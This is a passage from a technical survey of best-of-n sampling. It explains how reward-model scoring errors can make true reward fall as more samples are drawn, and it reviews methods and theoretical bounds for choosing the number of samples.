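The rule is a rough guide. It works well for smooth curves but can put the peak much too late when the reward model fails abruptly. Khalaf and colleagues give a smooth example in which the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at u = 12/13. The rule gives n = 12, and the true maximum is shared by n = 12 and n = 13. In the running example, the rule gives n = 19 instead of 4, because Q loses all its value at once at the 95th percentile, and even a small chance of crossing that point outweighs the modest gains below it.

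### How scoring errors bend the curve

To explain why Q might fall, Gui and colleagues begin with a simple model:

score = true reward + error

The true reward is bounded, and the error is independent of it. A very high score can then come from either a good response or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that half of all responses are correct, with true reward 1, and the rest have true reward 0. A correct response with score s must have had an error of s − 1, and an incorrect one an error of s. By Bayes' rule, with p as the probability density of the errors,

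odds of being correct = p(s − 1)/p(s)

If correct and incorrect responses are not equally common, this ratio multiplies the initial odds. The table gives the resulting probability that a response is correct for three standard distributions of the error, each with scale 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and the Student t distribution has heavier tails, especially with few degrees of freedom.

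| Score s | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of s becomes less likely relative to an error of s − 1 as s grows, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the ratio of the two likelihoods is constant above s = 1, so a score of 30 is no more informative than a score of 1. With Student t errors, the ratio falls back toward 1 as s grows. An error of 30 is almost as likely as an error of 29, so a score of 30 is only weak evidence of quality.

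For other bounded rewards, let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls for very large errors. Gui and colleagues prove that Q approaches

E[R e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

at the top of the ranking, where R is the true reward of a random response from the reference model and E is the average. There are three cases:

- For Gaussian errors λ is infinite, and the limit is the highest possible true reward. V(n) never falls.
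- For Laplace errors λ is a positive number, and the limit is between the average and the maximum. V(n) rises to a plateau.
- For heavy-tailed errors, such as Student t, Pareto or log-normal errors, λ is zero and the limit is the average true reward. If any n beats random choice, the best n is finite.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had earlier studied reward hacking under heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

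Whether Q can fall depends on whether the error density is log-concave, meaning that the slope of its logarithm never increases. Gaussian and Laplace densities are log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that with log-concave errors Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other error density in their model, Q falls somewhere for some true reward that takes only two values.

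The speed of these changes depends on the error distribution. With Laplace errors, the distance from the plateau shrinks geometrically, so extra samples soon become useless. With Gaussian errors on right-or-wrong tasks, the remaining error rate falls more slowly than any power of n, so gains continue but require very many more samples. With Student t errors, the advantage over random choice shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. For the right-or-wrong example with ν = 3, their formula and numerical check show accuracy falling gradually, from about 66% at n = 100 to 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000.

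They also calculated the best n for this kind of task, which was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best n, although it reduced the benefit of selection. This holds when the differences in true reward are small compared with the errors. When the errors are smaller, the peak moves to a larger n.

### When best-of-n becomes worse than random choice

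Independent errors cannot make best-of-n worse than a single random response, however heavy their tails. For any given error, a better response gets a higher score and is at least as likely to be selected. Selection therefore favours better responses or has no effect, so V(n) is never below V(1). Independent errors therefore cannot explain the worst measured cases, such as the 16.5 percentage points that Starling-7B lost on Python tasks compared with no selection. In those cases, the reward model's errors must depend on the quality of the response.

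Errors may vary more on bad responses. Gui and colleagues analyse Gaussian errors whose standard deviation depends on the true reward. If the standard deviation is largest at a single reward level, V(n) approaches that level as n grows. So if errors vary most on the worst responses, best-of-n eventually returns those responses.

To see why, suppose the errors in the earlier example have standard deviation 1 on correct responses and 1.5 on incorrect ones. The reward model still scores the correct response higher in 71% of correct–incorrect pairs. A response with a score of 2 is correct with probability 69%, compared with an average of 50%, but the probability drops to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. It drops because the wider distribution of incorrect responses produces far more extreme scores, which increasingly outweighs the higher average score of correct responses. Responses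 with low scores, about the bottom 35%, are also worse than average, as they should be. At the top, only the highest-scoring 0.8% of responses are worse than average, so a test of ordinary ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Right-or-wrong tasks require no model of the errors. Gui and colleagues show that the odds of correctness at quantile u are the overall odds multiplied by p₁/p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the score at that quantile among correct and incorrect responses. Q is below the average wherever this ratio is below 1. The overall distribution of scores is not enough, because it doesn't show which extreme scores belong to correct responses.

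### Tests on simulated data

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. In the main test, they spread true rewards evenly around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. They then added different kinds of errors, adjusted so that the correlation between score and true reward ranged from 0.5 to 0.95 in six steps. For each setting, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and applied best-of-n for n up to 512.

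| Errors | Predicted long-run behaviour | Result up to n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | keeps rising | rising in all 6 settings |
| Laplace | plateau | no supported fall |
| Student t, ν = 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 | returns to the average | supported fall in all 24 settings |
| Student t, ν = 10 | returns to the average | at the transition, no supported fall |
| Student t, ν = 30 | returns to the average | rising in all 6 settings |

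The last row is consistent with the theory because, with ν = 30, the return to the average is so slow that the peak is beyond n = 512. The simulated curve looks the same as one with Gaussian errors, although the two eventually go in opposite directions.

A higher correlation made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it. With ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32, and the loss by n = 512 fell from 0.50 to 0.30. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the loss was only 0.02. So a better reward model of the same type allows a larger n.

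A separate simulation used Gaussian errors that were about seven times as large on the worst responses as on the best. Four of the six settings had supported falls, with peaks at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest loss was 1.94, and since the true reward could not exceed 1.73, it must have ended below 0, the average for a randomly chosen response. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n still lost 0.60 after its peak. At the two highest correlations, the true reward did not fall within 512 samples. When the larger errors were on the best responses instead, all six curves were still highest at n = 512.

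Large errors on bad responses are harmful only if they are larger than the errors on good ones. In another simulation, the errors grew equally towards both extremes of the true reward, and no fall appeared. The distribution of true rewards also matters. Normally distributed true rewards have no upper limit, so extremely good responses also produce extreme scores. With this distribution, only 17 of 54 settings had a supported fall, compared with 24 of 54 in the main test.

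These simulations confirm the mathematics under conditions that Gui and colleagues chose, but they don't show which kind of error real reward models make. Under the independent-error model, one could find out by plotting how quickly high scores become rare among incorrect responses. Gui and colleagues did not try this with their public data, which has only 32 responses per prompt.

### Defects that a sample cannot reveal

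How many samples does it take for a small defect to show? Let two quantile reward curves be identical except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. Best-of-n can give different results for them only if at least one of the n samples is in that top fraction. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that

difference in V(n) ≤ reward range × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ reward range × nδ

where the reward range is the highest possible true reward minus the lowest. For a defect in the top 0.1%, the difference is at most 1% of the range at n = 10 and 10% at n = 100, but it can reach 63% at n = 1,000. The defect is almost invisible while n is far below 1/δ, and it has most of its effect once n is well above 1/δ.

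The peak can come much earlier than 1/δ, however. In the running example the defect covers the top 5%, so 1/δ is 20, but the peak is at n = 4. For a defect of any size δ, if Q(u) = u up to 1 − δ and 0 above, another sample helps only while (n + 1)² is less than 1/δ. The best n is therefore close to the square root of 1/δ.

| Defective top fraction δ | Best n | V at the best n | 1/δ | V at n = 1/δ |
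|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.619 | 20 | 0.324 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.814 | 100 | 0.359 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.938 | 1,000 | 0.367 |

With a good ranking, each extra sample soon adds very little, so a rare defect is enough to cancel the gain. For the 0.1% defect, V(31) is only 0.03 below what it would be without the defect. An experiment with few prompts could easily miss a difference this small, and the person running it might then choose n = 1,000 and lose more than half of the true reward.

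Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model usually makes harmless errors but occasionally makes heavy-tailed ones, V(n) eventually returns to the average, because the heavy-tailed errors come to dominate the extreme scores. This happens however rare those errors are, and making them rarer only delays it. If one response in 10,000 has such an error, V(32) changes by at most 0.3% of the reward range, but the limit as n grows can change from the highest possible true reward to the average.

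So no finite set of responses can guarantee that a larger n is safe. For any curve measured up to n = K, another quantile reward curve gives almost the same results up to K but has a V(n) that later returns to its average. Adding more prompts makes the measured part more precise but does not extend it beyond K. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses collected per prompt. Testing n = 200 directly requires at least 200 scored responses per prompt.

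## Choosing a fixed n from labelled samples

Someone who can label a sample of responses with their true reward can estimate V(n) and use the estimate to choose n. The labels may come from known answers, unit tests or human graders. Labelling and estimation happen once, before deployment. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, solves an equation for the n at which V(n) peaks. Gui and colleagues instead compute the whole curve and choose the best point on it.

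### How HedgeTune finds the peak

HedgeTune starts from the formula for V(n) as an average of Q(u) with density n u^(n−1). If we let n take any positive value, the derivative of V(n) is zero at the peak:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The bracket is negative for u below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly therefore moves probability from responses below that quantile to responses above it. The quantile is the 78th percentile at n = 4 and the 98th at n = 64. At the peak, this shift leaves the average true reward unchanged.

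The algorithm has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of M responses with both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile u in the pool.
3. For a trial value of n, multiply each response's true reward by (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1), add up the results and divide by M. This sum approximates the integral.
4. Adjust n with a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, until the sum is zero.
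5. Round n to the nearest whole number.

The sum uses each label directly, so fitting a smooth curve to Q first is unnecessary. HedgeTune solves similar equations for soft best-of-n and for Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the best.

In the running example, Q(u) = u up to the 95th percentile and 0 above it. The condition then reduces to

n(n + 1) = −1/ln 0.95 ≈ 19.5

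The solution is n ≈ 3.94, which rounds to 4, the best n in the earlier table. The nearest whole number isn't always the better of the two neighbours, but computing V(n) for both shows which one is.

The equation has no solution at n = 1 or above if V(n) only rises or only falls. If V(n) has several turning points, some solutions are minima and others may be only local maxima. The simplest safeguard is to compute V(n) for a range of n and compare the results.

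### Experiments with deliberately corrupted scores

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on data with a known defect. A small language model, Pythia 1.4B, wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The true reward was the score from a reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries. The proxy reward was the same score, except that the researchers reversed the relationship for the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, so that better summaries in that group got lower proxy rewards.

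They measured success by how often the returned summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than that of a randomly chosen summary, which is closer to a win rate than to an average true reward. They tested best-of-n up to n = 1,000, soft best-of-n with inverse temperatures up to 20, and Best-of-Poisson with rates up to 50.

With best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the best parameter for each. Soft best-of-n with a tuned inverse temperature largely avoided the fall. With only the top 5% corrupted, it did about 10% better than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. However, both rules used the same n, so at large n this compares a tuned rule with an untuned one. It does not show that soft best-of-n beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

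### Experiments with trained reward models

The second experiment used proxy reward models whose defects arose in training. The data contained 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing alignment methods, with 12,600 responses to each from a Pythia model of the same size. AlpacaRM supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxy models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of responses that AlpacaRM had ranked. For each size, they trained with both correct labels and labels with 25% random noise, using four random seeds for each, which made 32 proxy models. They applied all three rules to 800 of the prompts.

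The outcome depended on the proxy model:

- In some runs, the true reward rose to a peak and fell. Label noise made the fall more pronounced, and so did a smaller training set.
- In others it fell from the start. The best settings were n = 1 for best-of-n and an inverse temperature of zero for soft best-of-n, both of which amount to ignoring the proxy reward.
- In some runs with noisy labels, on 20,000 and on 80,000 pairs, the true reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose suddenly at large n.

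In the cases where true reward peaked, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen inverse temperature reached the same maximum as best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and its true reward then barely changed as n grew. Its advantage here was therefore that a large n did little harm. A user who could find the right n for best-of-n would have done equally well.

Any search that stops at the first decline would miss the late recoveries, which Khalaf and colleagues left for future work. They also note that an ordinary search over parameter values can find a good setting in this experiment, so the results support tuning in general more than they support solving the equation.

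In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they report that tuning also reduced reward hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues found almost no harmful rankings on these two tasks, but they used different combinations of models and only 32 responses per prompt.

### The exact curve from a finite pool

With K labelled responses to a prompt, we can calculate the average result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n responses. If the responses are ranked from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the one at rank j wins when it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. The average is therefore

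V̂(n) = Σ r(j) × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), summed over j from n to K

Here r(j) is the true reward at rank j, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a items. Gui and colleagues average this estimate over prompts. It is unbiased for every n up to K.

The four responses from Lambert's example illustrate this method. Their invented true rewards, in order of proxy reward, are 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4.

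| n | Chance that each rank wins, lowest to highest | Estimated V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

The estimate is highest at n = 2. HedgeTune cannot find this peak from these four responses alone, because its sum is positive for every n. The top response has u = 1, so it always adds its full true reward to the sum. The approximation needs a pool much larger than n. The exact curve works for a pool of any size, but only up to n = K.

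If Q has a single peak, Gui and colleagues recommend stopping at the first n where the estimated gain from another sample is zero or negative. But with noisy data, a chance dip can end the search too early, so it is safer to compare a short list of n values and choose the one with the highest estimated Q.

The peak can be located precisely only when the fall after it is substantial. For Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, the exact curve peaked at n = 3 in the answer-only format, and estimates that first smoothed Q in various ways gave 3 or 4. When the reward model's input also included the question, the exact peak was at n = 68, but the smoothed estimates ranged from 6 to 45. Overestimating n does little harm here, since accuracy at n = 256 was only half a percentage point below the peak.

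### Caps tested on separate data

An n that looks best on a sample may owe part of its advantage to chance. Gui and colleagues therefore chose n on one half of their data and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They applied the procedure to the 65 combinations of task and reward model in PPE:

1. On the first half, compare how often the top four of 32 responses are correct with the average for all 32.
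2. If the top four are worse, set n to the best value among 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32. Otherwise keep n = 32.
3. Measure the accuracy of this choice on the second half.

The table shows the average gain over always using n = 32, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The soft rule drew all 32 responses and picked one with probability proportional to e^(λu). The inverse temperature λ was also chosen on the first half.

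| Combinations | Gain from capping n | Gain from the soft rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |
| The 6 with a harmful top | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) |

The six harmful combinations account for essentially all of the average gain from capping, since 6 × 9.24 / 65 is 0.85. On those six, the cap and the soft rule performed almost equally well, but the cap needed far fewer samples.

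On the other 59, the soft rule lost about 0.2 points on average. Part of this loss may come from the values of λ Gui and colleagues allowed. Even at the largest value, 64, the rule picks the top response only about 87% of the time, so it could not reproduce best-of-32.

The caps recovered nearly all of the accuracy that the six reward models had lost by n = 32. However, the best n was 1 for four of the models, so most of the benefit came from not using the reward model. In such cases, it may be better to use the labels to improve the scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this by combining several language models and reward models and using a small labelled set to weight them. The calibrated combination improved steadily with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various single reward models.

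Gui and colleagues also tested how well the result for the top four predicts where a cap will help. Each of the 65 combinations gave two tests, one per half, and a cap produced a statistically supported gain in 9 of the 130 tests. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap helps gets a higher risk value than one where it doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing.

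| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top four against the average | 0.983 |
| Share of response pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so on these data ordinary ranking accuracy is enough to identify the reward models at risk. Choosing the cap still requires an estimate of V(n). The spread of the scores was worse than guessing, so it could not replace labels.

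### The number of labels

Estimating V(n) takes many labels when n is large, because best-of-n depends on a small share of the pool. By the usual formula for a weighted average, M labels give about the same precision as M(2n − 1)/n² equally weighted ones. The next table shows this for 1,000 independent labels on a task where the returned answer is correct 70% of the time.

| n | Equivalent number of labels | Standard error of V(n) |
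|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 2 points |
| 16 | 121 | 4 points |
| 64 | 31 | 8 points |
| 256 | 8 | 16 points |

A thousand labels are enough to detect a disastrous reward model at small n, but not to choose between n = 64 and n = 256. PPE had about 16,000 labelled Python programs for each reward model, and the confidence interval for the loss with Eurus-7B was still about 8 points wide.

Two properties of best-of-n reduce the labelling required. A label describes a response and doesn't depend on the proxy reward, so one can test any number of reward models on the same labelled pool. The quantiles require only proxy rewards, which are easy to obtain, so one can score many responses to each prompt and label only some of them. To compare values of n from 16 upwards, labelling the top quarter by proxy reward is nearly sufficient, because best-of-16 returns a response from the lower three-quarters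 only 1% of the time.

The quantiles must come from responses to the same prompt. Reward models trained on preferences learn only which response to a given prompt is better, so their raw scores are not comparable between prompts (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*).

### A judge model in place of the true reward

Where no exact check exists, Khalaf and colleagues suggest labelling the pool with a language model as judge, or with a stronger reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The method then finds the n that is best according to those labels. If the labels contain the same mistakes as the proxy, they will not show the fall in true reward.

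The running example shows roughly how accurate the judge must be. Suppose the judge misses some of the worthless responses in the top 5% and gives each one the value u that its rank suggests.

| Share of defects the judge misses | n chosen | True V at that n |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.619 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.599 |
| 75% | 11 | 0.495 |
| 90% | 27 | 0.229 |

A judge that catches half of the defects is good enough here, but one that catches a tenth leads to a choice of n that does worse than a single random response, which scores 0.451. Overall agreement with human graders can hide a judge's errors on the responses that the proxy ranks highest, just as benchmark results can hide a reward model's. A more relevant check is to have people grade some of those responses and compare their grades with the judge's.

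### Different prompts and changed models

A single n is a compromise between prompts. Suppose half the prompts follow the running example and the reward model ranks perfectly on the other half, with Q(u) = u. The best common choice is n = 6, which gives an average true reward of 0.73. Using n = 4 for the first kind of prompt and n = 32 for the second would give 0.79. If the kinds correspond to something visible, such as code and mathematics, choosing a separate n for each is easy.

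A chosen n can also become wrong when the reference model changes. Eurus-7B lost 1.1 points between its peak and n = 32 on Python programs written by Llama 3 8B, but 17.8 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. If Gui and colleagues had calibrated on Llama's programs alone, their rule would have kept n = 32, because the top four were better than average there. Keeping that n after a switch to Haiku would have meant the 17.8-point loss. A new reference model or type of prompt therefore needs a new labelled pool.

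### Setting n separately for each prompt

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 decide during sampling how many responses a prompt needs. They mostly aim to save computation:

- *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) weighs the reward of the best response against a cost per sample. Its experiments covered 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 responses for each combination.
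- *BEACON* (2025) updates an estimate of the prompt's reward distribution after each sample and stops when the expected gain in reward no longer covers the cost of another.
- *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts. It draws a few responses to each prompt first and uses their scores to decide where more would help.
- Jacobson and colleagues also count waiting time. Their method draws one batch, then uses its scores and the time it took to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. In simulations, it reached the same reward as best-of-n at a lower combined cost.

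All four treat a higher proxy reward as a better result, so they don't address a fall in true reward. A high enough cost may happen to stop sampling before the fall, but a low cost can make the result worse.

In the running example, suppose that samples arrive one at a time and each one's quantile is known. If the best quantile so far is a, another sample raises it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. The rule stops once this expected gain is less than the cost of a sample, so it returns the first response above a fixed threshold.

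| Cost per sample | Threshold quantile | Average number of samples | True reward | V(n) for the same fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.680 | 0.619 |
| 0.020 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.656 | 0.613 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 0.324 |

When the cost is low, the rule rejects every good response and keeps sampling until it gets one from the defective top 5%. When the cost is high, it beats best-of-n with the same average number of samples, because it stops at the first fairly good response, so a later defective one can't replace it.

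This suggests using labels to set the threshold instead of n. The best threshold in the example is 0.69, which gives a true reward of 0.69 with only 3.2 samples on average. In practice, the quantile of a response to a new prompt must be estimated from few samples. Jacobson and colleagues estimate it with a regression fitted on other prompts, but they choose when to stop based on cost rather than true reward.

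## Guarantees for best-of-n with a well-chosen n

Labelled samples can show which n works for one reward model and one set of prompts, but not how n should change when good responses become rarer, or whether another selection rule could do much better with the same scores. Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, address these questions. One proves that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible rule no matter which n is chosen, and the other proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. The results differ because the papers measure success and reward-model error differently.

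### Regret, squared error and coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with only three possible responses in one of its proofs. Here is a similar example with concrete numbers.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defective | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

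The guarantees compare best-of-n with a comparison policy, which can be any better way of producing responses. Here it always returns the good response. Four quantities matter:

- Regret is the average true reward of the comparison policy minus that of the selection rule. A single random response is worth 0.09 on average, so the regret at n = 1 is 0.81.
- The mean squared error is the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the reference model's responses. Only the defective response has an error, so the value is 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001. We write ε for its square root, 0.01.
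- The coverage coefficient C is the average, under the comparison policy, of its probability ratio to the reference model. The good response is ten times as likely under the comparison policy, so C = 10.
- The uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is the largest such ratio for any response. Here it is also 10.

The two coverage coefficients can differ greatly. If the comparison policy returned the good response 99% of the time and the defective one 1% of the time, C would rise only to 10.8, but C∞ would be 100, because the comparison policy would return the defective response a hundred times as often as the reference model does.

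In this example, best-of-n returns the good response if the draws include it and don't include the defective one. Therefore

V(n) = 0.9 × (0.9999ⁿ − 0.8999ⁿ)

The best n is 66, with a regret of 0.007.

### The upper bound

Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and R, and that n is at least a constant multiple of C log(R/ε). Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ R C log(R/ε)/n + √(n ε²)

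The first term is the loss from drawing too few samples, and the second is the loss from scoring errors. To derive them, Huang and colleagues consider a hypothetical rule that approximates the comparison policy using the same n draws. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio between the two policies, up to a cap. The rule misses some responses with ratios above the cap, and sometimes it accepts nothing. With a suitable cap, these failures lower the reward by about C log(R/ε)/n of the reward range.

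Best-of-n achieves at least as high a proxy reward as the imitating rule because it picks the highest-scoring response from the same draws. Its true reward can therefore be lower only because of errors in the proxy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the proxy's mean squared error on best-of-n's responses is at most n ε². The average error is at most the square root of this bound, √(n ε²), which gives the second term. The proxy's errors on the imitating rule's responses add a smaller term of order √(C ε²).

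With a perfect reward model, regret comes only from drawing too few samples. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a more detailed bound for this case, with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound applies to any ratio M that the comparison policy exceeds on at most half of its responses. If n is at least 2M log(1/δ), the regret is at most δ plus the share of the comparison policy's responses that exceed M.

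Setting the two terms in the bound of Huang and colleagues equal gives

n = (R C log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

and each term is then

(R C ε² log(R/ε))^(1/3)

This is the cube-root rate. For C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the logarithm is 4.6, n is about 277, and each term is about 0.17. The table below compares the terms with the actual regret in the three-response example.

| n | First term | Second term | Actual regret |
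|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.011 |
| 66 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.569 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem omits constant factors. Tracking the constants through the proof gives a guaranteed regret of at most about 0.49 for these values, at n near 770. The true optimum is n = 66, so the bound is far too pessimistic here, and its n is more than ten times too high.

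The formula is more useful for showing how n should scale. Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε multiplies the balancing n by 1.6 and lowers the regret rate by 37%. Making good responses ten times rarer multiplies the balancing n by 4.6.

### The best rate any rule can achieve

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit for every selection rule. For any rule and any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a case with that coverage and error in which

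regret ≥ ¼ √(C ε²)

In their proof, Huang and colleagues set the proxy reward to zero for every response, so it gives the rule no information. The true reward can still differ slightly from zero within the permitted squared error. They assign the higher true rewards to the responses that the comparison policy returns more often than the rule does.

For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, √(C ε²) is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for best-of-n. The theorem doesn't cover C = 10, so this comparison shows only the scaling. The limit also applies to the worst case with a given coverage and error. Other cases can be easier, which is why best-of-66 can have a regret of only 0.007 in the three-response example.

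Huang and colleagues use two constructions to show that the gap between 0.17 and 0.03 is real and does not come from a loose proof.

The first example, for large n, has one response with probability 1/(2n) and a proxy reward that is too high by √(n ε²). This uses half of the permitted squared error. The response has the highest proxy reward, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is drawn, which happens in at least 39% of runs. At n = 277 and ε = 0.01, the overestimate is 0.17 and the regret is at least 0.065. The square-root growth in the upper bound is therefore unavoidable.

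The second concerns small n. The possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reference model produces response i with probability 3/4ⁱ, and the comparison policy produces it with probability 1/2ⁱ up to a cutoff. The ratio of the comparison policy's probability to the reference model's starts at 2/3 and doubles with each response up to the cutoff. Beyond the cutoff, the ratio is constant. With the cutoff at response 20, C is 7.7, but C∞ is about a million.

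Now suppose that only responses from some number k onwards are valuable. The comparison policy returns one of these with probability of order 1/2ᵏ, but each draw from the reference model produces one with probability of order 1/4ᵏ. A rule that uses far fewer than 2ᵏ draws rarely has a valuable response to choose from, so its regret is of order 1/2ᵏ. For every n, some k makes this regret about 1/n, whichever rule chooses among the draws.

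Drawing too few samples can therefore lose about 1/n in true reward, and drawing too many can lose about √n × ε. The two losses are equal at n = ε^(−2/3), where each is ε^(2/3). The general limit on the loss is of order ε when C is moderate. Best-of-n's loss at this n is about 5 times the limit when ε = 0.01 and about 22 times when ε = 0.0001, so the relative gap grows as the reward model becomes more accurate. Chi-squared regularized selection reaches the limit.

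For any fixed n, the theorem constructs a bad case, and the bad case for a small n differs from the one for a large n. This rules out any formula that sets n from C and ε alone. The theorem leaves open whether labelled responses could identify a much better n for a particular prompt and reward model.

### Uniform coverage and right-or-wrong answers

The gap closes, up to a logarithm, when C∞ is not much larger than C. Huang and colleagues prove that for n of at least C∞, again up to constant factors,

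regret ≤ R e^(−n/C∞) + √(n ε²)

If no ratio exceeds C∞, the first term now falls exponentially with n. Each draw can serve as a draw from the comparison policy with probability 1/C∞, so the chance that all n draws fail is at most e^(−n/C∞). About C∞ log(R/ε) samples are therefore enough, and they give regret of order √(C∞ ε² log(R/ε)). This matches the general limit except that it has an extra logarithm and C∞ in place of C.

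In the three-response example, the formula gives n = 46. The actual regret at n = 46 is 0.011, much closer to the optimum than the 0.025 at n = 277.

Tasks with right and wrong answers satisfy this condition. Suppose the reference model is right with probability p, and let the comparison policy be the reference model restricted to right answers. Every right answer is then 1/p times as likely as under the reference model, so C and C∞ are both 1/p. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, both are 50.

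Huang and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-n with a tuned n performed about as well as their more complex rule in experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They expect a larger difference where quality has many levels, such as when a grader judges a whole proof and not just its final answer. Their experiments don't test this directly.

### Win rate in place of average reward

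Sriraman and Block question whether average true reward is the right measure for open-ended tasks. People usually judge chat responses by comparing them, so a numerical true reward is partly artificial. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by the win rate against a random response from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. Regret is then the comparison policy's win rate minus the selection rule's.

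They measure the reward model's error in the same way. The pairwise error d is the average disagreement between the proxy and true rewards about how two random responses rank. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie in only one of the two rewards counts as ½.

They also replace the coverage coefficient C with a more flexible quantity, the excess mass E(M), which is the probability removed by capping the comparison policy's probability ratio at M. In the three-response example, the comparison policy has a ratio of 10, so E(M) is 1 − M/10 for M up to 10 and zero above that. In general, E(M) is at most C/M.

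For every n, Sriraman and Block prove that, up to constant factors,

win-rate regret ≤ n d log(1/d) + E(n/log(1/d))

Their proof moves from the comparison policy to best-of-n in three parts:

1. They replace the comparison policy with the closest policy whose ratios don't exceed M, and judge it by the proxy reward. The cap costs at most E(M). The change of judge costs at most M d, because the capped policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference model does.
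2. They compare the capped policy with best-of-n, judging both by the proxy reward. A rule that tries to imitate the capped policy from n draws loses at most ½ e^(−n/M), and best-of-n does at least as well as that rule on the same draws.
3. They change the judge of best-of-n back from the proxy reward to the true reward. This costs at most n d, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely.

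Adding the parts gives a bound with explicit constants for any M:

win-rate regret ≤ E(M) + (M + n) d + ½ e^(−n/M)

Choosing M = n/log(1/d) then gives the main result. (The sum is slightly stronger than the stated theorem, since its first term doesn't need the logarithm.)

In the three-response example, d is 0.00011. With M = 10, the bound is lowest at n = 61, where it guarantees a win-rate regret of at most 0.009. The actual regret there is 0.004, and the true optimum is n = 66. Minimizing the bound therefore gives a nearly optimal n in this example, but only because we know every probability and reward.

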